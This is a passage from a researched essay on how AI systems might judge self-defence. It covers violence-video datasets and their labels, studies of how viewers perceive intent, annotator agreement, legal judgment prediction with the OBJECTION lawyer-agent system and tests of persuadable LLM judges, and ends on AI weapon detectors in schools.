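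Each training video is labelled as a whole, with no times for the events in it. Only the 290 test videos have times. Several annotators marked when each event happened, and the dataset's builders averaged their answers. Averaging can settle a disagreement about when an event started, but not one about whether an act was attack or defence, because those two labels have no midpoint.

XD-Violence is larger. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Not only Look, but also Listen*, collected 4,754 videos with sound, totalling 217 hours. The counts in *Aligning First, Then Fusing* (2025) add up to 2,405 violent videos and 2,349 non-violent ones, taken from films and YouTube. The violent ones cover six types of event, according to *Modality-Aware Contrastive Instance Learning with Self-Distillation for Weakly-Supervised Audio-Visual Violence Detection* (2022). Sound could help with labelling intent, because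 a shout of "drop the knife" is evidence about who is afraid of whom. But researchers usually score programs on how well they pick out violent frames, so flagging an attacker's punch counts the same as flagging the punch that stops him.

The third collection, RWF-2000, has the coarsest labels. *RWF-2000* (2019) describes 2,000 five-second clips from surveillance cameras, with one label for each whole clip. Each label is either violent or non-violent, according to *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* (2022). Five seconds will rarely show how a fight began, so the clips would omit most of the earlier events that *Barnes v. Felix* requires courts to consider.

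Researchers still use the older footage. *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses UCF-Crime and describes an extension called UCF Crime2Local, in which Landi and colleagues marked when and where in the frame the event takes place for 100 of the anomalous videos. These labels are more precise, but a box drawn around a fight contains both fighters and doesn't distinguish between them.

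### What viewers see

People could add the missing labels by watching the clips and saying who is attacking, but their answers would depend partly on how each clip was filmed and played, and on who was watching.

At John Lewis's murder trial in 2009, jurors watched surveillance footage of him shooting a Philadelphia police officer during an armed robbery. They saw it at normal speed and in slow motion and had to decide whether he had planned the shot or fired by reflex. They concluded that he had planned it, and he went to death row. His lawyers argued on appeal that the slow motion had biased the jury, and lost.

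*Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) tested the lawyers' idea in four experiments with 1,610 people, using footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in professional football. Slow motion can make viewers see an act as more intentional. In one experiment, described in Business Insider's *Juries are more likely to convict people if they watch slow-motion video*, one group watched a shooting at normal speed and another watched it 2.25 times slower. The slower version made people feel that the gunman had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had really passed.

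*Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016) reports four further experiments with 2,737 people, in which seeing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it, according to a blog's copy of the abstract. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?* reports that juries that saw both versions were still about 55 per cent more likely to agree unanimously on first-degree murder than juries that saw only the normal-speed version.

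Experts may be less susceptible to the effects of slow motion, though the evidence is mixed. In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, elite officials gave similar intent scores at normal speed and in slow motion. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, referees who watched tackles in slow motion chose harsher punishments. The two findings are compatible, because a referee can think a foul is more serious without thinking it was more deliberate. Ordinary annotators don't have a referee's training, and stepping through a clip frame by frame slows it far more than the experimenters did. Dataset builders could at least keep the playback speed constant, or record it.

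Camera position also affects how viewers judge intent. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments comparing a camera on a person's chest with one that films the same person from a few metres away. In two of them, an actor bumped into another actor while both cameras recorded, and viewers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the bump was intentional. With male actors the average was 2.66 for the body camera and 3.25 for the other camera, and with female actors it was 2.79 and 3.58. Among 250 people who watched real police incidents, including two shootings, those who saw body-camera footage rated the officers' acts as less intentional (5.10 against 5.61), blamed the officers less and recommended lighter punishment.

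Viewers of body-camera footage may judge the wearer's acts to be less intentional because they pay less attention to a person they can hardly see. The researchers tested this explanation with plainly deliberate acts, such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin. The average rating was 4.97 when the body camera showed nothing of the wearer and 6.46 when his arms or feet were visible, about the same as the 6.40 for the outside camera. Adding the wearer's name and photograph made almost no difference, so viewers seem to need to see him move. Two experiments gave no support to the researchers' other explanation, that viewers put themselves in the wearer's place and make excuses for him. A later study, *Look there!*, also found that people who watched body-camera footage judged officers' acts to be less intentional.

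A dataset that mixed body-camera clips of police with fixed-camera clips of civilians would therefore tend to understate the officers' intent. A classifier trained on it could wrongly learn that police act less intentionally than civilians.

The largest differences came from the viewers' own backgrounds. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a car chase that began when police clocked Victor Harris at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone and he refused to stop. After about seven minutes, Officer Timothy Scott rammed Harris's car from behind, and the crash left Harris paralysed. Eight justices held that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's account after seeing the police video, and the Court put the video on its website so that the public could judge. Justice Stevens dissented. He thought the same video supported the lower courts, which had ruled for Harris.

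Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans, with a list of facts that both sides accepted. One was that Scott had rammed the car on purpose, so his intent was not in dispute. About 75 per cent of the viewers agreed that the danger Harris posed justified deadly force. But agreement varied by group. On a six-point scale, it averaged 3.51 among Black viewers and 4.55 among white viewers, and 4.01 among liberals and 4.80 among conservatives.

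Kahan and colleagues then used the answers to estimate how particular kinds of juror would respond. They imagined Ron, a rich, white, conservative businessman from Arizona, and Linda, a Black, liberal social worker from Philadelphia. They estimated that 93 per cent of people like Ron and 67 per cent of people like Linda would agree that Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death. The gap was much wider on the question of blame, which called for a value judgement: 94 per cent of Rons but only 29 per cent of Lindas would say that Harris was more at fault than the police. The researchers warn that their viewers, unlike real jurors, heard no lawyers and did not discuss the case with each other. Annotators also usually label cases without hearing lawyers or discussing them with each other.

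### Actors, participants and invented cases

A researcher who tells an actor to knock over a cup on purpose knows the correct label before anyone watches the scene. This is how Turner and colleagues could tell that the 4.97 figure was too low. They could not have made that check with YouTube footage, where the person's intent is unknown.

An actor playing a robber doesn't intend to steal anything. He is following an instruction, and probably trying to make the robbery recognisable, whereas a real robber may be trying to look harmless until the last moment. A classifier trained on staged attacks may therefore learn to recognise acting. The film scenes in XD-Violence also contain music and close-ups that directors use to show the audience whom to fear, and security cameras don't provide these cues.

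The people in a fight know more about their own intentions than any viewer, but they also have the most reason to lie. The gunman who wanted the car keys will say that he saw a knife, and if he has killed the second man, nobody may be left to contradict him. An honest defender may misremember what happened in two frightening seconds. An admission is better evidence because it harms the person who makes it, but a dataset made up only of admissions would leave out nearly everyone who claims self-defence. For most clips taken from the internet, the dataset's builder could not find the participants.

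People can also label intent differently when they read a written account than when they see the footage. In their last experiment, Turner and colleagues gave 203 people eligible for jury duty in Illinois a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a stopped car. The startled driver accelerated and crashed. People who read only the report gave an average intent rating of 2.10. Among those who also saw video, the average was 3.09 with body camera footage and 3.63 with dashboard camera footage. The experiment could not establish which rating was closest to the truth.

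Synthetic cases have labels that are correct by construction. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) starts each case as a small symbolic world of facts, rules and an order of priority among the rules. A solver, a program that works out what follows from them, computes the label. The wording comes from templates and has no effect on the label. No person or language model assigns the label, so a viewer's background cannot affect it. The method can test whether a program can apply rules, but the paper states that the result is "not a miniaturized legal corpus".

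In a synthetic version of the car park, the second man's intention to stab the gunman would be a given fact. A program could learn from many such cases what follows legally from that intention, but it would not learn to recognise the intention in a real person. The theorem prover of Bringsjord and colleagues had the same limitation, since it reasoned correctly from facts that somebody had typed in. Computer-generated video would not help much either, because the classifier would learn the video makers' assumptions about how attackers and defenders move.

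### Labelling facts and labelling violations

A developer could give up on labelling intent and ask annotators only about visible facts, such as whether a weapon is out, the other person is advancing or there is an exit, then have software apply the legal rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tried this approach on much easier questions and found that it gave harsher answers than people do, even though it looks more objective than asking people for the judgment directly.

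The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people who had not seen the code said whether each feature was present in each item. If a person said yes to any feature, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another 20 people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

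For all four codes, factual answers produced more violations than direct judgements of whether the rule was broken, though the two methods should logically give the same result. If a meal high in sugar breaks the rule, anyone who thinks a meal is high in sugar should also think it breaks the rule. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the factual group for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The gap was often wider on items that people found hard to classify. For meals, 63 per cent of the hard items got significantly different labels from the two groups.

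Balagopalan and colleagues found that telling the first group what the labels were for, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap. It also made no difference whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it. The researchers suggest that people judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt because a mistaken verdict may harm someone, whereas a mistake about sugar only misdescribes a meal.

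Classifiers trained on the factual labels were also harsher. When tested against people's direct judgements, they were less accurate and produced more false positives than classifiers trained on those judgements. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from randomly corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels, or from discarding between half and 95 per cent of the training data. For the online comments, training a small language model on direct judgements instead of factual labels raised accuracy by more than 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent from replacing it with a larger model.

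The experiment deliberately left out features that depend on anyone's state of mind, so it is only indirect evidence about self-defence. It also used rules in which every feature counted against the person, whereas in self-defence some facts count in the defender's favour. The software will be too harsh on the gunman if annotators are too quick to say that he pointed a weapon, and too lenient if they are too quick to say that the second man was advancing. The experiment does not show which error would be larger, but there is little reason to expect them to cancel out.

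Asking about intent and then calculating the verdict from the answers may go wrong in the same way. In the experiment with the police report, people who read only the report gave the lowest ratings for intent, yet 73 per cent would have charged the officer with assault, compared with 49 per cent of those who also saw the body-camera video. Turner and colleagues had not expected this, and found that ratings of intent only weakly predicted decisions to charge.

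### Measuring disagreement

Before using any labels, a builder would normally check how often annotators agree. Suppose that two people watch 100 violent clips and label the main use of force in each as attack or defence:

| | Second annotator: attack | Second annotator: defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: attack | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First annotator: defence | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

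They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 clips, so raw agreement is 88 per cent. That sounds good, but both of them chose attack nine times out of ten, so they would often have agreed even if they had been labelling at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If each annotator kept the same proportions but chose clips blindly, both would say attack with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would say defence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved:

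κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score is low because, as the table shows, the annotators agreed on only four of the 16 clips in which at least one of them saw defence. If each had instead labelled half the clips as attack and half as defence, the same 88 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

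For comparison, *ValueScope* (2024) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56 for annotators' judgements about social norms in online comments. The researchers had already trained the annotators and repeatedly revised their instructions. Such training can raise agreement by teaching everyone the same convention, but it can't supply a missing fact. If every annotator calls the man in the car park an attacker because he is holding the gun, the label may still be wrong even though they all agree.

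The two annotators disagreed on 12 clips, but whoever builds the dataset still has to label each one. The usual solution is to ask more people and record the majority view. Suppose five people label each clip. On one clip all five say attack, and on another three say attack and two say defence. Majority voting gives both clips the same label, so a classifier trained on these labels cannot learn that the second clip was doubtful.

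A probability label keeps the split. The first clip gets 1.0 for attack and the second gets 0.6. The difference affects training, because a classifier learns by adjusting itself to reduce a penalty. With a common penalty, if the label is *q* and the classifier gives attack a probability of *p*, the penalty is

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If majority voting has turned the 3–2 clip into *q* = 1, the penalty is 0.51 for a classifier that outputs 0.6 and only 0.01 for one that outputs 0.99, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. If the label is *q* = 0.6, the penalty is lowest, at 0.67, for an output of 0.6, and rises to 1.85 for an output of 0.99. Training then favours an output that matches the annotators' split.

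For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) gathered 625,000 judgements on 32,000 real-life stories that raised ethical questions, nearly 20 per story, and published the spread of opinion on each one. They concluded that many situations are naturally divisive, in which case recording a single answer would misreport what people think.

But 0.6 is the share of annotators who chose attack, not the probability that the man was attacking, and it depends on who the annotators are. On the estimates of Kahan and colleagues, the label "justified" for the *Scott v. Harris* video would be about 0.87 from a group of Rons and 0.36 from a group of Lindas, so majority voting would give opposite answers. A 3–2 split can also occur because a van hides the second man's hand, or because everyone can see what happened but people disagree about how much danger justifies a shot. A longer video might resolve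 the first kind of disagreement but would do little to resolve the second.

### The choices open to a dataset builder

The cheapest choice is to label only what people can see, such as weapons, blows, distances and exits. Annotators can check one another's work, and the labels suit a program that only detects guns. Combining the labels into a verdict later would be a problem. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that builders disclose how they collected their labels and warn users about this.

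If the program is meant to judge lawfulness, the builder should show annotators the legal rule and ask them to apply it, because that is the judgement the program has to reproduce. The experiments on meals and dress codes suggest that no shortcut gives the same answers. Labelling this way is expensive. Twenty judgements for each of the 950 anomalous videos in UCF-Crime would make 19,000, each taking longer than judging a photograph of a dog. The builder would also have to choose a jurisdiction, because a shot that is lawful in Germany may be a crime in Hawaii.

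Asking annotators for reasons costs even more, but it would help separate missing facts from differences in values. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), five people judged whether an action was acceptable in a pictured situation and explained their answers in writing. Another worker then reviewed the explanations, and the researchers discarded judgements whose explanations made no sense. For clips of violence, a dataset builder could record each annotator's reasons, background and playback speed, so that later users could see whether a 3–2 split came from missing facts or from the mix of annotators.

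Annotators should also be able to answer "cannot tell". That is the right answer for the original car park clip, and forcing a choice between attack and defence would record five guesses as data. Tired or cautious annotators may overuse this answer, but a builder could limit that by asking what further fact would settle the matter, since someone who has watched the clip properly can usually name one.

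Staged scenes are more useful for testing a classifier than for training it. A crew could film the car park scene four times, opening with a robbery, a knife attack, a rescue or an arrest and ending each version with the same few seconds. A classifier should be able to distinguish the versions when given the whole scene, but it has no basis for doing so when given only the ending. If it then labels the gunman a robber with high confidence, it will be wrong in three of the four versions.

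## Training on court judgments of self-defence

A court hears both sides, decides whether a killing was murder or lawful self-defence, and in many countries publishes its reasons. Its decision provides a label for whether the force was lawful, which annotators of video can only guess. Researchers use these judgments for legal judgment prediction, in which a program reads a description of the facts and predicts what the court decided. The program usually predicts the charge or the sentence, and less often whether the defendant was guilty. Most of the newer programs are large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots.

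As a training label, a verdict has advantages over a viewer's opinion of a clip. Witnesses have testified, and lawyers have tested their accounts. The court has applied one legal system's rules on imminence, necessity and proportionality, so the label already includes the value judgements on which annotators disagree. A program that could reliably predict self-defence verdicts would have learned something close to the legal test without anyone having to write it as rules.

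### Problems with verdicts as labels

Acquittals are scarce in the published data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note in *Beyond Guilt* (2024) that the Chinese datasets for this task come from public cases that all ended in guilty verdicts. A program trained on them learns to match facts to crimes, but it has no examples in which the right answer is that no crime was committed.

The clearest cases of self-defence may never reach a judge. If a longer clip from the car park showed the second man running at the gunman with a knife, a sensible prosecutor would drop the case, and there would be no judgment to learn from. Courts hear only the cases that somebody thought worth prosecuting, so even a complete set of verdicts would overrepresent doubtful claims of self-defence.

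The descriptions of the facts are also unreliable. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, points out that judges write them after deciding the verdict and the sentence, so they filter the facts and leave out the uncertainty of the trial. A judge who convicts the gunman will write that he demanded the car keys, because the judge has decided that he did. A program that predicts "guilty" from this text may only be detecting a conclusion that the judge has already written into the facts. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that the facts in a criminal judgment follow the prosecution's account, which is meant to justify a conviction, even when the court acquits.

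Verdicts can also go out of date while the statute stays the same. In 2020 China's supreme court, its highest prosecuting body and its police ministry issued joint guidance on legitimate defence, as Chinese law calls self-defence. They criticised the habit of siding with whoever had died or been hurt, and told officials to judge from the defender's position at the time rather than in calm hindsight. They also said that an attack is still in progress if the attacker has paused, or others have briefly stopped him, but he could realistically resume it. A court that convicted a defender in 2015 for hitting a man who had just lost his knife might acquit on the same facts today. A program trained on older judgments would reproduce the practice the guidance was meant to correct, and one trained on both old and new judgments would have opposite labels for similar facts in its training data.

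### The search for innocent cases

CAIL, a widely used Chinese dataset, dates from 2018, before the guidance, and has no cases with innocent suspects. In *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, An, Huang and colleagues (2022) searched for such cases among the decisions not to prosecute that Chinese prosecutors publish online. Because prosecutors also drop cases for other reasons, such as the suspect's death, two graduate law students read each decision and kept the small share that concerned innocent people. The researchers added these 462 cases to CAIL and called the result CAIL-I.

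Five existing types of model predicted the right outcome in 82 to 91 per cent of CAIL-I cases. An and colleagues then tested whether the models presumed innocence. They used a Chinese theory in which every crime has four elements: a person who can bear responsibility, an interest that the law protects, harmful conduct and a guilty state of mind. When they deleted every sentence about one element, most of the models failed to change their answer to "innocent".

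Deleting sentences is a good way to test whether a model notices missing proof, but it doesn't cover self-defence. A man who deliberately kills an attacker satisfies all four elements as the researchers list them. He is innocent because of an additional fact, the attack, and the test cannot show whether a model would take that fact into account.

Zhang and colleagues produced innocent cases in bulk by rewriting guilty ones. A language model picked out the sentences that mattered to the verdict, retrieved the relevant law and changed the story so that the accused was innocent. It could, for example, reduce the amount of timber in an illegal logging case to below the legal minimum for the offence, or make the accused in an injury case the victim of an attack. The rewriting sometimes went wrong, such as by treating a fracture as a minor injury, so the model checked its own output and five legal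 annotators inspected random samples over five rounds. Half of the cases in the finished dataset, LJPIV, are innocent, and a fifth of those involve self-defence or necessity.

The researchers tested three Chinese language models specialised in law. They scored them partly by F1, which combines precision (the share of cases put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of cases belonging there that the model finds):

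F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the rewritten CAIL cases, the best of the three models averaged 0.295 across the categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. It named the right charge in 61.07 per cent of guilty cases but identified none of the innocent cases as innocent. It had learned to assign a charge to every case description, so it got self-defence cases wrong even when the text clearly described self-defence.

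In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training on LJPIV raised the accuracy of two general-purpose models to about 87 per cent on new cases from the same source. But the machine-written cases may be too easy to spot, so a program could score well by learning to label strange stories "innocent". In one that Jeong and Lee reproduce, a husband chokes his wife until she stops moving, supposedly to prevent her from jumping off a building, then locks the door in case someone comes in and hurts her.

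Jeong and Lee built Natural Innocent, a dataset of 3,412 judgments by South Korean trial courts, with 1,291 convictions and 2,121 acquittals. In 1,464 of the acquittals, the prosecution had not established the offence. In 431 the act was justified, and in 226 the court could not blame the defendant. Jeong and Lee found the acquittals by searching for legal terms, and a police investigator checked which of the three groups each belonged to.

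Of the 431 cases about justification, 118 came from the search term "self-defense" and ten from "excessive defense". The rest came from terms for other justifications, such as the victim's consent. Another 29 cases, which the dataset groups under blame, came from the term "mistake of justification". That term would cover a case in which a man shot someone because he mistook a phone for a knife.

A set of 118 cases from one country is a small basis for conclusions about self-defence. The search would also have missed judgments that described self-defence in other words. Still, the cases are real court decisions rather than examples written to train a machine.

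### How OBJECTION works

OBJECTION, the system that Jeong and Lee tested on this dataset, tries to correct the bias towards guilt without any further training. The same language model plays a judge and a defence lawyer, with different written instructions for each role. It first sorts the facts under four headings: who acted, against whom, what he physically did and what his state of mind was. It then considers offence, justification and blame in the German order. Each stage has three steps:

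1. The judge reads the facts and gives a provisional answer with reasons. It may consider only the question for that stage, so at the offence stage it must ignore even an obvious case of self-defence.
2. The lawyer reads the facts and the provisional answer, then writes a defence that quotes the facts. If it has no point to make, it writes "No Objection".
3. The judge reads the defence, adopts only the points that are consistent with the facts, and gives a final answer.

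If *X* is the description of the facts, *M* the model as judge and *A* the same model as lawyer, the steps are

*j* = *M*(*X*), *d* = *A*(*j*, *X*), *y* = *M*(*j*, *d*, *X*),

where *j* is the provisional answer, *d* the defence and *y* the final answer. A final answer in the defendant's favour at any stage ends the case with an acquittal. The system convicts only if the defendant loses all three.

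At the justification stage, the lawyer is instructed to look for signs that the victim was at fault, that danger was imminent or that the act was unavoidable. If the judge has set too strict a standard, the lawyer should argue that the defendant had to act urgently, and there is no prosecutor to reply.

Jeong and Lee illustrate the system with a real case that began with a card game in Seogwipo, South Korea, in November 2019. A 76-year-old man lost money, quarrelled with the other players, went home and came back at about 2.26 a.m. with a knife. He cut the defendant on the abdomen and elbow, shouting that he would kill him. Someone took the knife and threw it onto a sofa. The defendant knocked the man down, pressed a knee against his neck and called the police. Six minutes later he called again to ask why they had not come. The man kept struggling and threatening to kill him, and the defendant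 kept his knee in place for about ten minutes, until officers arrived. The man died of asphyxiation.

The program listed the two phone calls under state of mind, as evidence that the defendant wanted to hold the man until help came. At the justification stage, the judge provisionally found that the killing was not justified, because the danger had ended once the man was disarmed and on the floor, and ten minutes of pressure on an elderly man's neck was excessive. The lawyer replied that the danger continued while the man struggled and made threats, that the restraint lasted so long only because the police were slow, and that the man had started the violence. The judge then changed its answer to "justified".

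Whether the attack was over is a real legal question, and China's 2020 guidance would give the lawyer some support on it. But the lawyer also wrote that the defendant had no other safe way to restrain the man, which isn't established in the facts. The only detail given is that "someone" took the knife, so another person may have been in the room and able to help. The final answer accepted that there was no reasonable alternative, although the judge was instructed to ignore anything beyond the facts. Jeong and Lee do not state the real court's verdict in this example, so we can't tell whether the answer was right after the lawyer changed it.

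Police investigators who rated the lawyer's arguments in 50 cases were more impressed. They gave its arguments at the justification stage an average of five out of five for staying within the facts. But the claim that the defendant had no alternative went beyond the facts, so it should have lost marks.

### Fewer innocent people convicted, more guilty people acquitted

A model that Jeong and Lee trained on LJPIV classified 82.93 per cent of the innocent defendants in Natural Innocent as guilty. OBJECTION reduced this error rate to 16.69 per cent using Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For acquittals based on a justification, the error rate was 17.40 per cent (75 of 431 cases).

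The trained model is an easy one to beat, because it also called 50.12 per cent of guilty defendants innocent. In other words, it was more likely to acquit the guilty than the innocent. A better comparison is with the same small models working through the same stages without a lawyer. Jeong and Lee tried this with Qwen and with two other small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B:

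| Model, on Natural Innocent | Innocent cases called guilty | Guilty cases called innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% |
| Qwen with lawyer | 16.69% | 31.29% |
| Gemma, no lawyer | 90.19% | 1.16% |
| Gemma with lawyer | 29.89% | 36.10% |
| Llama, no lawyer | 36.73% | 45.08% |
| Llama with lawyer | 46.39% | 19.05% |

For Qwen, adding the lawyer corrected about 1,440 wrongful convictions and caused about 275 extra wrongful acquittals. In a separate experiment on LJPIV's machine-written innocent cases, the lawyer caused more wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction it avoided. It cut the share of innocent cases called guilty from 53.21 to 10.71 per cent, but raised the share of guilty cases called innocent from 3.93 to 33.93 per cent. With 280 cases of each kind, that is 119 fewer wrongful convictions and 84 more wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee accept this trade-off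 because a wrongful conviction is irreversible and a wrongful acquittal can be corrected, though other uses may call for a different balance.

Llama does not fit the pattern, because it already acquitted many guilty and innocent defendants without a lawyer, and the full system made it convict more of both. Jeong and Lee also tested two commercial models, which improved less than Qwen. The share of innocent defendants convicted fell from 76.75 to 61.95 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.71 to 58.46 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen's drop to 16.69 per cent is a result for one small model, and it is not safe to expect the same from others.

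Part of the improvement seems to come from a general bias towards acquittal. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to the model trained on LJPIV and tested it on another set of Chinese cases, the model classified 99.60 per cent of guilty defendants as innocent. On Natural Innocent, adding the lawyer also improved results about as much in cases where the prosecution had failed to establish the offence as in cases of justification. Most of the prosecutions that failed to establish the offence did so for lack of evidence, a weakness that a prosecutor's account of the facts would not normally reveal. But the bias cannot explain all of the improvement, because Qwen with the lawyer acquitted 83 per cent of innocent defendants and only 31 per cent of guilty ones.

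Of the 404 guilty defendants whom this version acquitted, 171 faced charges of assault or bodily injury. According to Jeong and Lee, such errors typically came from giving too much weight to a claim of self-defence when both people had joined in the fight. The car park case is a dispute of this kind if each man says the other attacked first, and an unopposed defence lawyer would tell only one man's story.

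### Stronger models and persuasive arguments

The main OBJECTION tests used models with seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The leading commercial models of 2026 are much more capable. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on real criminal cases from 18 countries, giving them recordings, still images, written evidence and the relevant law. Across 128 test cases, GPT-5.6 identified the exact charge in 89.06 per cent and the right type of outcome in 96.88 per cent. The figures for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, were 47.66 and 62.50 per cent.

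The researchers also had lawyers write two faulty judgments for each case, one applying the statute while ignoring the circumstances and one relying on unsupported grounds. In eight cases, GPT-5.6's outcome was closer to a faulty judgment than to the court's, and in seven of those, that faulty judgment was the one that ignored the circumstances. A similar error in a self-defence case could mean convicting the defender because he killed someone intentionally. But the main scores combine 18 types of charge and do not show how the models handled self-defence. The cases are also public, so some of the models may have been trained on them, although Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes.

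Wu had twenty language models play jurors of different backgrounds and politics in 500 invented American cases. The defendants offer justifications such as self-defence, or other reasons for leniency. In one case, a woman has killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a struggle. He had sent her threatening messages, and she says he came at her with a bottle. The models judged cases with and without a statement from the defendant.

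The defendant's statement left roughly 70 to 80 per cent of most models' verdicts unchanged. It made 8.8 per cent of GPT-5.5's verdicts more lenient and 9.0 per cent harsher. For Claude Opus 4.6, it made 7.9 per cent more lenient and 13.7 per cent harsher, so a defendant who explained herself did slightly worse on average. The simulated juror's politics and the match between the juror's and defendant's backgrounds also affected the severity of the verdict. No court decided these cases, so the figures cannot show which verdicts were correct.

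An advocate's skill can influence a decision more than the defendant's plea does. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. The appeals were not chosen for self-defence. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups decided the cases. Some of these set-ups used the same model with more or less time to reason. Each judge saw the facts and one argument per side, written by different advocates.

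Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each would win about half the time. For a pair of advocates that won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* cases against each other, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the result is 0.25, the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half. Every judge was persuadable to some extent. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won about 72 per cent of cases before GPT-5.1, 73 per cent before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90 per cent before one DeepSeek model. Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge should respond to good arguments, but a defendant's chances should not depend so heavily on which program wrote his defence.

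Results that change when the parties and their arguments are presented in a different order are harder to excuse, because the order has no legal importance. Swapping it reversed the result in 11 per cent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 58 per cent for the smallest GPT model with minimal reasoning. That small model had seemed the hardest to persuade, but the reversals suggest that it favoured neither advocate by much because it was poor at telling a strong argument from a weak one.

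Another of their experiments helps to explain OBJECTION's results. The judge model first decided a case without any arguments. It then received its own answer and an argument for the other side, much as OBJECTION's judge receives a defence after its provisional verdict. GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 6 or 11 per cent of cases, depending on how much it reasoned, but Qwen3-8B did so in 78 or 84 per cent. The Qwen model in OBJECTION is an older one of about the same size, so its changes of verdict may be partly due to a small model's tendency to accept whatever argument comes last. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, also changed its answer in more than half of these cases.

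### A written record and a live scene

A program that predicted every verdict correctly would still rely on facts that somebody else had established. Jeong and Lee give another example from Natural Innocent in which two men quarrel in a car. The passenger gets out, kicks the door and punches the driver. They grapple and fall, and the passenger dies of a head injury. In the text, the driver grapples with the passenger "to restrain the victim while being assaulted". This wording reveals his purpose and who attacked whom, although the researchers say that a model must infer his innocence from the context. A roadside camera would have recorded two men struggling and falling over, without any statement of the driver's purpose.

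A written record also includes what happened later. In the card-game case, it gives the time the police arrived and the cause of death. A machine watching at 2.30 a.m. would have had neither fact, and would have had to judge the knee on the man's neck while he was still alive and making threats. It also could not have waited long for a legal argument. On the machine-written cases, OBJECTION with Qwen took an average of 6.77 seconds to process a description that was already complete.

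The presumption of innocence is also less helpful outside court. At trial, usually only one person needs protection from a mistaken conviction, so it makes sense to give him the benefit of the doubt, but in the car park, as with the gun locks, giving one man the benefit of the doubt puts the other at risk.

Turning a scene into text can lose information that matters to the verdict. When Tu and colleagues replaced the audio in their cases with a written description, the average score of a system built on Qwen3.8-27B fell by 24 points, more than twice the loss from removing any other component. People had written those descriptions after the event, with time to replay the recording. At a live scene, the machine would have to extract the facts from its own cameras and microphones before it could apply the law.

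## Detecting threats with cameras and sensors

A program that watches a scene through a camera can report four kinds of thing. In the car park, they would be:

1. An object: there is a pistol in the picture.
2. An act: one man is pointing the pistol at another.
3. A purpose: he wants to rob the other man.
4. A legal status: he has no justification for pointing it.

A single sharp video frame may be enough to detect a pistol, and a few more will show where it is pointing. The holder's purpose and legal status depend on facts that the video may not capture.

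The weapon detectors in American schools detect objects. Some also react to how a person holds or moves an object, which brings them closer to detecting an act, but they aren't designed to determine why the person has the object or whether that is legal. In a school, a confirmed gun is reason enough to call for help because hardly anyone except a police officer may bring one in. It would be a much weaker reason in a public car park in a state that lets people carry guns.

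### From the camera to the police

One type of system uses a school's existing security cameras. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the software labels each object in a frame, for instance as a dog, a person or a possible gun, and sends images of possible guns to people who check them. ZeroEyes, a company in Pennsylvania, trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, as Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. Its reviewers' screens stay blank until the software finds something. If the reviewers agree that it is a gun, they alert the school or the police. The whole process is claimed to take under five seconds.

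Human review does not catch every mistake. At a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, the ZeroEyes software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, the reviewers apparently let the alert through, and the school went into lockdown. The principal then asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun and that the software was roughly right about the pose.

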